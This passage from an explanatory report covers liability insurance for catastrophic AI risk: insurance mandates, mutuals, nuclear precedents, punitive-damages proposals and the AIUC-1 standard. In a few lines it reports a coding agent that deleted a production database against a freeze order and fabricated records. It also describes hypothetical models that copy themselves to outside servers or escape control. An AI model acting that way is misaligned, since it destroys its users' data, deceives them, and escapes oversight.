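# Insurance against catastrophic AI risk, and audits and other measures until it exists

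## What liability insurance does and what a catastrophic AI loss would be

Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees to pay any damages its policyholder comes to owe other people, in return for a yearly payment. Drivers, surgeons, shipowners and nuclear plant operators carry it, often because a law or a customer requires them to. Lawyers, economists and a handful of start-ups now ask whether it could also cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also ask whether an insurer with its own money at stake would make those companies more careful.

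In this report, catastrophic AI risk means the chance that an AI system causes or enables severe harm to third parties: mass casualties, or damage of about half a billion dollars or more. Insurers use "catastrophic" for losses of a few hundred million dollars, while people in AI policy tend to mean something far worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes this difference and calls the worse kind "societal-scale" risk, with a rule-of-thumb threshold of $50 billion. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the growth of this market. He has done a good deal of the research on insuring AI catastrophes, though he finished the main academic paper before he joined the firm.

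### How a claim passes through a policy

The policyholder pays a yearly premium, and in exchange the insurer promises to pay for losses up to a policy limit. The policyholder bears the first part of any loss, called the retention. Insurers pass on part of their own risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that handles payments for small shops. The company pays $150,000 a year for a policy with a retention of $250,000 and a limit of $5 million, and its insurer has bought reinsurance for whatever it pays beyond $2 million on any one policy. The agent misdirects payments, the shops sue, and a court awards them $7 million. The company pays the first $250,000. The insurer pays the next $5 million, $2 million from its own funds and $3 million from the reinsurer. The company owes the remaining $1.75 million, and if it doesn't have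 that much, the shops won't receive their full award.

An exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy, could have left the company owing all $7 million. A January 2026 standard form from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for the American industry, lets insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Many policies, however, neither include nor exclude AI losses, so the insurer may have to pay for losses it did not price into the premium. The industry calls this silent cover, while affirmative cover expressly includes AI losses. Trout and colleagues classify more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as silent as of March 2026. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial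 Intelligence*, see little cause for concern. They argue that existing liability policies already cover AI losses, and they expect affirmative cover to develop alongside those policies, as it did for cyberattacks.

### Compensation, pricing and prevention

A liability insurance policy can provide three separate services, and it may provide one without the others. The most obvious is compensating victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90 percent of all payments to victims of torts, the wrongs for which people can sue.

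Insurance pricing can reduce risk before anyone is hurt. A policyholder pays the premium whether or not a loss occurs, so if the premium rises with the danger, the policyholder has a reason to reduce it. An insurer that charged every developer the same premium could compensate victims just as well, but it would give no developer a reason to be safer than the others.

An insurer can go further and try to prevent losses by inspecting its customers, turning away those who fall below a standard, or paying for safety research. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) uses house fires to explain the motive. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, who don't pay for that protection, so homeowners spend too little on it. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gets most of the benefit, so it has reason to insist that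 houses be fire-resistant. In 1894, when electrical equipment had begun to cause a new kind of fire, property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers tested and certified that equipment.

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Someone who has insured a bicycle may stop using the second lock. The retention is partly a remedy, since the owner still loses something if the bicycle is stolen. Adverse selection means that the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy when the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. If a dental insurer charges everyone the same and cannot examine their teeth, people with bad teeth sign up first, the insurer raises its price to cover them, and people with good teeth leave. Insurance for frontier AI is open to the same problem because a developer knows much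 more about its models than any underwriter (the person at the insurer who decides which risks to accept and at what price).

Even without insurance, liability is a weak deterrent to people who cannot pay the damages a court would award. Lawyers call them judgment-proof. A driver with no savings, for example, could not pay for half a million dollars of injuries, so the threat of a court order gives him little reason to slow down. Companies can also be judgment-proof if the accident is big enough. In 2025, Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a sudden liability of $20 billion, that many AI start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if their investors stayed calm. Both have grown enormously since then, but a high valuation would be of little help in paying damages if the disaster frightened investors away.

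Insurers reduce harm on balance only if they prevent more harm than the moral hazard of insurance creates. Trout calls the difference the net regulatory effect. It can be negative, and in his model it can be positive only where companies took too little care to begin with, because an insurer cannot improve on a policyholder that already takes the right amount.

### Four sizes of loss

Much of the confusion about insuring AI comes from people having different disasters in mind, so it helps to sort losses by who could pay for them.

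| Loss | Example | Who could pay | What insurance could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A chatbot invents a refund policy | Ordinary business policies | Compensate, price and prevent |
| Large, up to about $20 billion for one company | A cyberattack that disrupts firms worldwide | Private insurers and reinsurers | All three, if someone sells the cover |
| Beyond private capacity | A pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI | States | Compensate in part; price and prevent with weaker incentives |
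| Nobody left to compensate | Human extinction | Nobody | Price and prevent, indirectly |

Routine AI losses have already happened. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. A coding agent from the software firm Replit deleted a production database and fabricated about 4,000 records, despite instructions to freeze all changes. Trout and colleagues list both cases among common failures. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover such losses, though that could change quickly if more policies exclude them. The losses are small and fairly frequent, so insurers can learn from claims much as they do with cars.

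The $20 billion figure comes from Trout's 2025 paper and is a judgment based on existing policies, not a calculation. The largest property and liability policies he could find, for airlines and nuclear operators, provide cover in the low billions. Some companies hold several, and he judged that no company's total exceeds $20 billion. He puts the surplus of the whole American property and casualty industry, its spare capital for all kinds of losses, at about $1.1 trillion. A year later, he and his colleagues wrote that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private capacity without exceeding it. That is roughly consistent with the earlier figure, although it refers to the total cost of an event rather than one company's cover. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost about $10 billion worldwide, would be within private capacity.

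Developers today can buy cover for only a small fraction of that ceiling. OpenAI's cover stops at roughly $300 million, or 1.5 percent of $20 billion, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fathom, which funded the report, has an interest in its conclusions because it developed the model of government-licensed verifiers that the report recommends. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout, and several of the AI disasters that people fear would take one of those forms.

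Trout argues that if insurers did sell cover for large losses, its most valuable part might be prevention. Insurers ordinarily pool many small, independent risks across many customers. Pooling works badly for rare, enormous losses, especially when they hit many policyholders at once. On Trout's account, an insurer that has knowingly accepted such a risk can protect itself mainly by working out how the accident might happen and making the customer guard against it. Critics of regulation by insurance dispute how often insurers do this.

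A catastrophe could cause losses beyond what private insurers can pay. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at over $10 trillion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a 2026 study that draws on nuclear accidents, concludes that only governments, alone or together, can reliably pay in full once claims exceed private funds. Private insurers could still cover the first layer of such a loss, which would give them a reason to prevent the disaster. But an insurer that has promised $10 billion loses $10 billion whether the damage comes to $50 billion or $5 trillion, so it gains nothing from a measure that only makes a huge disaster smaller. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that the government charge for the remaining risk through a compulsory fee on each large training run. The government would set the fee after surveying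 experts, including the developers, on the likelihood of specified disasters.

Insurance cannot compensate for extinction or anything close to it. Governments are judgment-proof too in that case, as the same paper observes, and the fee becomes in effect a tax that makes a developer pay now for a risk that no court could punish afterwards. Insurance could then help prevent such a loss only indirectly. A model that escapes its developer's control and commits a string of expensive crimes is an insurable accident, and the safeguards an insurer demands against it might also work against a worse escape. This seems reasonable, but it depends on the worst outcomes having smaller versions. An insurer that covers only lesser accidents has no reason to look for a route to extinction that involves none of them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would instead have courts add punitive damages for harms that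 correlate with uninsurable ones. Trout objects that such harms may be hard to find, which is much the same difficulty, and that judges and juries would be guessing at the correlation.

### Why liability law comes first

All of this assumes that the developer would be legally liable, because a liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. If a court would not hold the developer liable, the developer has little to insure, the insurer has little to lose, and neither has a financial reason to spend on prevention. American factories offer a precedent for insurers trying to prevent harm once liability is clear. States made employers clearly liable for injuries to workers in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout credits insurers with a good share of the decline, but machinery was also improving,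 and it is unclear from the dates alone how much each contributed.

In the United States it is hard to say what a frontier developer would owe after a catastrophe. A July 2026 study of 559 federal opinions, described in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, found that judges have mainly applied existing rules. One such rule is negligence, under which victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That may be difficult while the industry has no settled practice to measure the developer against. Under strict liability, the developer would pay however careful it had been. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, favours strict liability for catastrophes, up to a cap and on the developer alone, as with nuclear power. But Mark Geistfeld of New York University argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that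 strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off, if the gain in safety is smaller than the rise in what they pay to insure against injury.

The law on causation is also unsettled. If a criminal uses a model for an attack, or if the harm involves a chain of agents from several companies, the developer can argue that someone else caused it. Developers also cap their liability in contracts with business customers, as CSIS notes, though such contracts do not ordinarily bind bystanders. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to report their safeguards to the state. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that would have assigned liability for certain catastrophes more clearly.

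In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It protects individuals who suffer injury, damage to their property or loss of data. A business that lost a month's income because an AI system brought down the power grid would have to rely on national law.

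### Short timelines and the interim

"Short timelines" usually means the view that AI able to do most research, or to cause a catastrophe, will arrive within a few years. Experts disagree about this, some of them by decades. The view matters for insurance because insurance markets grow slowly. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. People who expect dangerous systems in the 2040s can work on designing and building the best insurance regime, but those who expect them in two or three years need to find measures that could replace insurers in the meantime, especially in preventing a catastrophe.

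The candidates are mostly forms of checking. An audit is an outside party's examination of a company or system against stated criteria. Certification is a statement, usually based on an audit, that a company or product meets a standard, such as the UL mark on electrical goods. Neither sets money aside for victims, and Trout and colleagues add that firms selling such checks have little to lose if they get the answer wrong, whereas an insurer pays for its mistakes. Under self-regulation, the companies in an industry write their own rules and enforce them on one another. American nuclear operators do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

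## The case for requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophe

American nuclear operators inspect one another, and the law also requires them to carry liability insurance. Some of the people most worried about AI want a similar requirement for frontier developers. Cristian Trout has made the most detailed proposal, in papers from 2024 and December 2025. Gabriel Weil wants compulsory insurance as part of a wider reform of liability law. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has also called for mandatory insurance.

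The first argument for requiring insurance is that developers would not buy enough of it by choice. A company that thinks a disaster very unlikely will find the premium too high. Insurance also does little for a company that a disaster would bankrupt, because most of the payout would go to victims the company could never have paid itself.

In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. He would cap their liability to keep premiums affordable, but set the cap well above what they could pay from their own funds. He doubts that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would improve safety. At that level, a developer has probably already taken the precautions available to it, so a higher cap would mainly lead it to scale back its work.

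### Why developers may take too little care

The 2025 paper replaces this argument from precedent with a two-step model. Trout first looks for distortions, the reasons companies take too little care even though courts can hold them liable. These distortions determine how much insurers could get companies to take more care. He then asks under what conditions insurers would do so.

Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on preventing catastrophes, because up to that point each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Competition leads it to spend only $60 million. Once insured, it takes slightly less care and would spend only $50 million. If its insurer requires safeguards that raise its spending to $80 million, the developer spends $20 million more than it did without insurance. If the insurer requires no safeguards, the developer spends $10 million less than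 it did without insurance.

Trout sees the most room for improvement where large accidents could hurt people who are not the developer's customers. Developers already have a reason to stop chatbots from inventing facts, because a bank that loses money this way can take its business elsewhere. People who aren't customers can't put that pressure on a developer. Trout's example of such an accident is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

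The race for market share makes this worse, because work to guard against a disaster that may never happen wins a developer no customers before its next funding round. Developers' investors expect the market to be enormous, and some of the people involved think even more is at stake. Trout cites Bengio's warning that a company far enough ahead could turn economic dominance into political control.

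As evidence of neglect, Trout cites news reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after releasing the model. He also cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts said safety research should have higher or much higher priority. This evidence suggests neglect, but we can't use it to estimate how much any company underspends, since the survey was about the priority of safety research in general and not the budgets of particular companies.

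Safety research also benefits rivals. If a developer pays for research that finds a better way to control an untrustworthy model, its competitors can use the method once it is published. An insurer that covered every developer would gain whichever of them used the method, so it would have more reason to fund the research than any single developer. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to fund work on entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products it currently insures.

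Developers share a reputation too. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the public turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Likewise, an AI company that cuts corners keeps all the savings, but the harm to its reputation spreads to other developers. Trout thinks a common insurer could make the companies police one another. But a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide damaging information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, such information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle, which protected the industry's reputation without making any reactor safer.

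Requiring insurance also helps when developers are overconfident. Start-up founders tend to be optimists, and the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Economists call this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overvaluing the prize. The threat of a lawsuit ten years from now won't change the plans of a founder who thinks there is no chance of disaster, but he would still have to pay an insurance premium this year.

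Judgment-proofness completes the list of distortions, and it is the one on which Trout and Weil disagree.

### When insurers would correct them

Insurers don't always study a risk closely before covering it. When losses are small and frequent, they can sell cheap policies with low limits and adjust the price as claims come in. When the first claim may run to billions, they have to study the danger beforehand. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of their attention. Insurers can also scrutinize a few large customers more easily, since inspecting five developers costs less than inspecting five thousand small businesses.

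Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. In Trout's review, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased harm and at best reduced it slightly, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, reduced harm. These studies are better evidence than anecdotes about good or bad insurers, but they may apply less well to frontier models, which change much more from year to year than storage tanks do.

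A mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders, has a clear interest in preventing their losses, and its members know the industry it insures. Trout finds that most of the well-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Even scholars who doubt that insurers can regulate an industry accept that mutuals and specialised insurers can.

The legal condition is the most likely to fail. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm, but also by helping its customer avoid blame. Under negligence, courts tend to judge a company's care against the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the entire industry could therefore limit its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low, and might even discourage research that would raise them. Strict liability removes this incentive because the developer pays for the harm regardless of what its rivals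 do. Trout's case for a single insurer is much stronger under strict liability, but American law does not clearly provide it for AI.

Crime is another difficulty, because if one developer strengthens its safeguards against bioterrorists, they may turn to another developer's model. An insurer of only the first developer would count this as a success but an insurer of both would not, which is another argument for concentrating coverage in fewer insurers.

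### Two ways to write the law

A mandate could satisfy very few of these conditions. Trout compares a version that he expects to achieve little with the one he recommends.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophes named in the law |
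| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the failure of critical infrastructure, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Permitted insurers | Any, including pure captives | Highly rated insurers only, and no pure captives |
| Result Trout expects | Insurers compete for customers and wait for claims data, while the largest developers insure themselves | The ordinary market cannot supply the cover, so a mutual or a forced pool forms |

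A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, and a pure captive insures only that firm. Google and Microsoft already have captives. If a captive could satisfy the mandate, Google could pay premiums to its own subsidiary, and after an accident the loss would still fall on Google's shareholders. No outside insurer would have examined the models or had the chance to refuse coverage. Smaller developers without captives would have to buy whatever coverage the market offered, so the rule would hurt the companies least able to afford it and hardly affect the largest.

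Requiring $2 billion of cover while barring captive insurers is meant to create a shortage. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a steep price, but that the market probably wouldn't supply much more than $500 million. Developers would then have to organise cover themselves or wait for the state to do it.

Trout's first choice is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers would jointly own. They would pay premiums according to their risk and receive any surplus back. They could also lend it engineers, since few people outside the companies understand frontier models. No single developer would control the board.

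The alternative is a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers together cover a risk that the normal market won't take. Insurance regulators must approve the pool, and governments can compel insurers to join. Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual and prevent somewhat less harm, so he would use it mainly as a threat to make developers cooperate. In a January 2026 piece for a wider audience, he proposed a gentler order, in which the government would first endorse a voluntary mutual and would impose a mandate and a pool only if that failed. A federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, already shields insurers from much of antitrust law, though a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

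Both routes would probably lead to one insurer covering nearly every frontier developer. That insurer could demand safeguards, since a developer that disliked its terms could not go elsewhere. However, a mutual of five or so fierce competitors would be an odd institution, because each member would want it to look closely at the others' models but would have good commercial reasons to keep its own work private.

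### What nuclear insurers do

Trout's main evidence that such an insurer would do its job comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that covers nuclear operators' liability to the public and has a monopoly on some of the cover the law requires. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants and send the operators reports and recommendations. The inspections also affect each site's Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its basic premium, so a badly run plant may pay more than a well-run plant of the same kind.

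The pool's ratings seem to distinguish safer plants from more dangerous ones, which an AI insurer would also need to do. Trout relies on research by John Gudgel, who found that the ratings correlate with reports from the federal regulator and with a normally private safety index kept by the industry's own inspectors at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

A mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers other risks at the same plants. Operators must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's policies. The institute's inspections influence their premiums, so a warning from the inspectors can cost an operator money before anything has gone wrong.

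Trout admits that the operators already had liability insurance at the time of Three Mile Island, which weakens the example. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without that insurance. He takes the episode as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers owned by outside investors, since the mutual and the institute came after the accident.

A less encouraging explanation is that the operators may have needed an accident to make them act. From 1975, American operators had to share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, but they would pay only after it happened. They did not set up a mutual insurer or an effective system of mutual inspection until the 1979 accident frightened them. Trout concludes that companies need to pay premiums in advance, which may also be right.

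### What the cover would cost

Trout reports that annual premiums for a few hundred million dollars of cover would likely be about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. If those rates held for $2 billion of cover, a developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. This is only an illustration, because he doubts that the ordinary market would sell that much cover at any reasonable price.

Frontier developers could afford the premium. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue, roughly one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was over $65 billion. The premium would be 0.2 to 0.3 percent of that. The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported over $40 billion for OpenAI, which would make the premium 0.3 to 0.5 percent. The same premium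 would be far too high for a small developer. In mid-2025 Trout put the yearly revenue of Mistral, a French start-up, at about $30 million, a quarter of the lower premium. He suggests that if a mandate covered such companies, the required insurance could grow with their activity.

The rate is still very high compared with other insurance. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, or $1 million to $10 million for $2 billion of cover. The AI quotes are 12 to 200 times as high.

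Insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand. The quotes don't show how much of the price is this extra charge, so they can't be used to work out the probability of disaster. Insurers commonly aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of their premiums in claims. Ignoring the extra charge, and assuming every claim used up the whole policy, a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage would correspond to one such loss per developer every 17 to 42 years.

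### Could the developers pay for a catastrophe themselves?

In 2024 Trout's first reason for a mandate was that developers could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. By the end of 2025 he had changed his mind, to his surprise, after testing whether each developer could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, his upper limit for private insurance cover. His figures are from mid-2025 and are now badly out of date for two of the companies.

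Anthropic then had annualized revenue of about $2 billion, so the $20 billion liability equalled ten years of revenue. At $65 billion in annual revenue, it equals less than four months' worth. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, so the liability equalled about a year and a half of revenue. At $40 billion, it equals six months' worth. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) gives a much higher figure from unnamed sources, at which the liability would equal three and a half months of revenue.

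Developers spend heavily on chips and data centres, so despite its revenue OpenAI would probably still have to raise money to pay the damages. Its valuation was $300 billion when Trout ran his test. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes a single funding round that would exceed the entire $20 billion. Investors might be less generous in the week after a catastrophe, but both companies still look much more likely to pass the test than they did in mid-2025.

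Smaller developers probably still fail it. Cohere, a Canadian company, had annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2025, and even if that has since grown tenfold, it is only a twentieth of the liability. Trout thought xAI, which had similar revenue, was financially safer than that revenue implied, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backed it. That seems too generous, since shareholders don't ordinarily have to pay a company's debts.

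The updated test supports Trout's later view for losses of around $20 billion, but it also makes the rest of his argument more important. Under a $2 billion policy, a solvent developer facing a $20 billion judgment would lose $18 billion and its insurer $2 billion. Because the insurer would have less at stake than the developer, Trout's case depends on it being more attentive, less hurried and better placed to act for the whole industry. Trout doesn't think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, so a rule about cash reserves would not satisfy him. Such a rule would provide money for victims but wouldn't bring in anyone new to inspect the models.

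Weil is more concerned about larger losses. A liability of $200 billion would make developers judgment-proof again, because it is about three years of Anthropic's current revenue and ten times what Trout thinks private insurers could cover for one company.

The two also disagree about who should pay first. According to Trout, Weil would have the insurer pay only after the developer had exhausted its own assets. This keeps moral hazard low because the developer can lose everything before the insurer loses anything. Trout objects that being close to bankruptcy can also distort a company's decisions. Weil's arrangement would also give the insurer little reason to care about accidents that the developer could survive.

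### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's proposal starts with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already applies strict liability to such activities because they are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully.

Strict liability does not solve the problem of judgment-proofness, which is that a company cannot pay damages beyond its assets and insurance. In the magazine Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensating for those deaths would bankrupt the developer and use up any plausible insurance policy, so the law would give the developer no further reason to prevent a second million deaths.

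In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes holding developers liable for the risk of an uninsurable disaster before one happens. If a developer caused a smaller harm that it could pay for, and the harm came from the same kind of risk, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened.

Suppose a developer releases a model without proper safeguards, with a 1 in 10 chance that the model escapes the developer's control and does $50 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it causes a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the developer could never pay $10 trillion and so has little reason to take that cost into account. Under Weil's proposal, a court would charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe if the smaller accident happened. The court would have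 to add $10 billion to the $50 million, because a 1 in 10 chance of paying $10 billion is an expected cost of $1 billion.

A company may be unable to pay a $10 billion award, so the plan also needs insurance. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk by Weil describes a framework of strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Tying coverage to danger fits the purpose better than Trout's mandate, which sets a minimum coverage limit for a few companies, but it requires somebody to measure that danger first.

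The court would also have to decide which accidents warrant punitive damages. Punishing a developer because its chatbot libelled someone would do nothing to prevent a pandemic. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Otherwise a developer might pay to eliminate small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

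Trout thinks courts would struggle to make this judgment. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability also has trouble with uninsurable risks when smaller accidents are unlikely to come first, because there would be no earlier case to bring. Trout would instead have the government insure these risks and charge developers according to the danger, so they would pay before any accident. He would return the money to the industry by matching contributions to research on reducing uninsurable risks. But officials would then have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without any past accident to go on.

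Weil's plan would need new laws or courts willing to go beyond current law, because American law generally requires victims to prove negligence and tightly limits punitive damages. Weil is confident in this description of the law but says his remedies are much more controversial.

### Would a mandate stop development?

If the law requires $2 billion of cover and nobody sells it, the law unintentionally bans frontier development. Trout calls a halt for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory. He disagrees with the argument, which people who would welcome a halt might make, that an activity nobody will insure is too dangerous to allow. Whether insurers will cover a risk depends heavily on their appetite for it, and they may refuse more because they lack data than because the activity is dangerous.

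He answers that the state can create the supply of insurance. Utilities largely stayed out of nuclear power until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which insurers pooled their funds and the government promised to cover losses beyond what the pool covered. Trout and colleagues say that promise gave private insurers the confidence to enter the market.

A new mutual would still need money on its first day. Suppose five developers each paid $120 million to $200 million a year. Their premiums would total $600 million to $1 billion, so the mutual would need two to three and a half years to collect enough for a single $2 billion claim, even with no other expenses. The members could each contribute $400 million upfront, which the largest could afford, or the mutual could buy reinsurance. A sensible statute would start the duty to insure only once a mutual or pool was ready to sell the policies.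 Until then the statute would protect nobody, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects dangerous systems soon.

### Would it crowd out public regulation?

Legislators who passed an insurance mandate might feel they had dealt with AI safety, and government might never acquire its own expertise. Trout calls this a very warranted concern and doesn't claim to settle it. But private rules sometimes help bring about public ones, which supports his case. American car insurers lobbied the government to require airbags in new cars and developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did.

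Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung described tort law as mostly a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects that subordinate role and argues that liability directly addresses the central policy problem. But he accepts that liability cannot do everything. For example, he would not hold a developer responsible for harm its rivals cause if its progress pushes them to hurry and take more risks.

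The nuclear example also counts against relying on insurers alone. Trout argues that the industry's self-policing works partly because a federal regulator can revoke an operator's licence and could always impose stricter rules. Frontier developers in the United States don't need a licence to train a model, so an AI mutual with an uncooperative member could not turn to a regulator with comparable powers.

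## The case that a voluntary market will form by itself

A mandate would be unnecessary if companies bought enough insurance by choice. Some people expect them to, because businesses that use AI already want cover and a few insurers already sell it. Cristian Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that such a market can improve AI safety faster than regulation can. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it when they wrote, so all three had an interest in the market they described. Trout also favours a mandate for frontier developers, which suggests he doesn't expect the market to deal with catastrophes on its own.

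### From house fires to AI contracts

Supporters of this view cite fire insurance as their main precedent. Philadelphia's wooden houses stood close together in the 1700s and often burned down. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first mutual fire insurer. It encouraged people to build in brick, taught them how to prevent fires and improved the firefighters' equipment.

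The three authors give no figures for fires before and after 1752, so we can't tell how much the insurer achieved. They also credit car insurers, who set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, with contributing to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but more than half of the century had passed by then.

Proponents of a voluntary market expect AI customers to start it. A bank won't buy an AI product it can't trust, so the seller buys insurance to reassure the bank. The insurer covers the product only if the seller adopts certain safeguards, and auditors check that the safeguards are in place. Better safeguards mean fewer claims and cheaper cover, which brings in more customers.

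Something like this has already happened with copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises, because customers had come to expect them. Smaller companies bought insurance to make their own promises credible.

Businesses also say they want more cover. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, in which over 90 percent of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to generative AI. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. People say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do, but this is at least evidence of interest.

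### Existing policies and the cyber precedent

Abraham and Sharkey base their optimism on cyber insurance, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They want courts to expect affirmative AI cover to grow too, though only "tiny bits" of it exist so far. They also want courts to consider each kind of liability separately. If insurers were reluctant to cover libel by a chatbot, for example, a court need not conclude that nobody would insure injuries caused by a robot.

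Until dedicated policies spread, older ones cover some losses from AI. If a doctor relies on an AI system and harms a patient, the doctor's malpractice policy may pay. One in five insurance professionals told the broker Gallagher that their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business.

Older policies don't always cover AI. In Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Phil Dawson of the specialist insurer Armilla describes a property company that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to buy a special policy instead. Dawson's firm sells special policies, but the problem is real, since nobody wrote the older contracts with AI agents in mind.

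AIUC considers the same silent cover dangerous because insurers haven't priced it. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Dattani answers that large companies hold back from using AI until someone has measured and managed the risk.

Silent cover can compensate victims, which is Abraham and Sharkey's main concern, but it does little to prevent harm if the insurer never asked whether its customer uses AI.

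### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC is the most complete example of the system the optimists envision. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Kvist had been one of Anthropic's first employees, and Dattani had been chief operating officer of METR, which measures what AI models can do.

Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for AI agents in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Each domain contains controls, which are safeguards a company must have. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, counts more than 50 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, which probably explains the difference.

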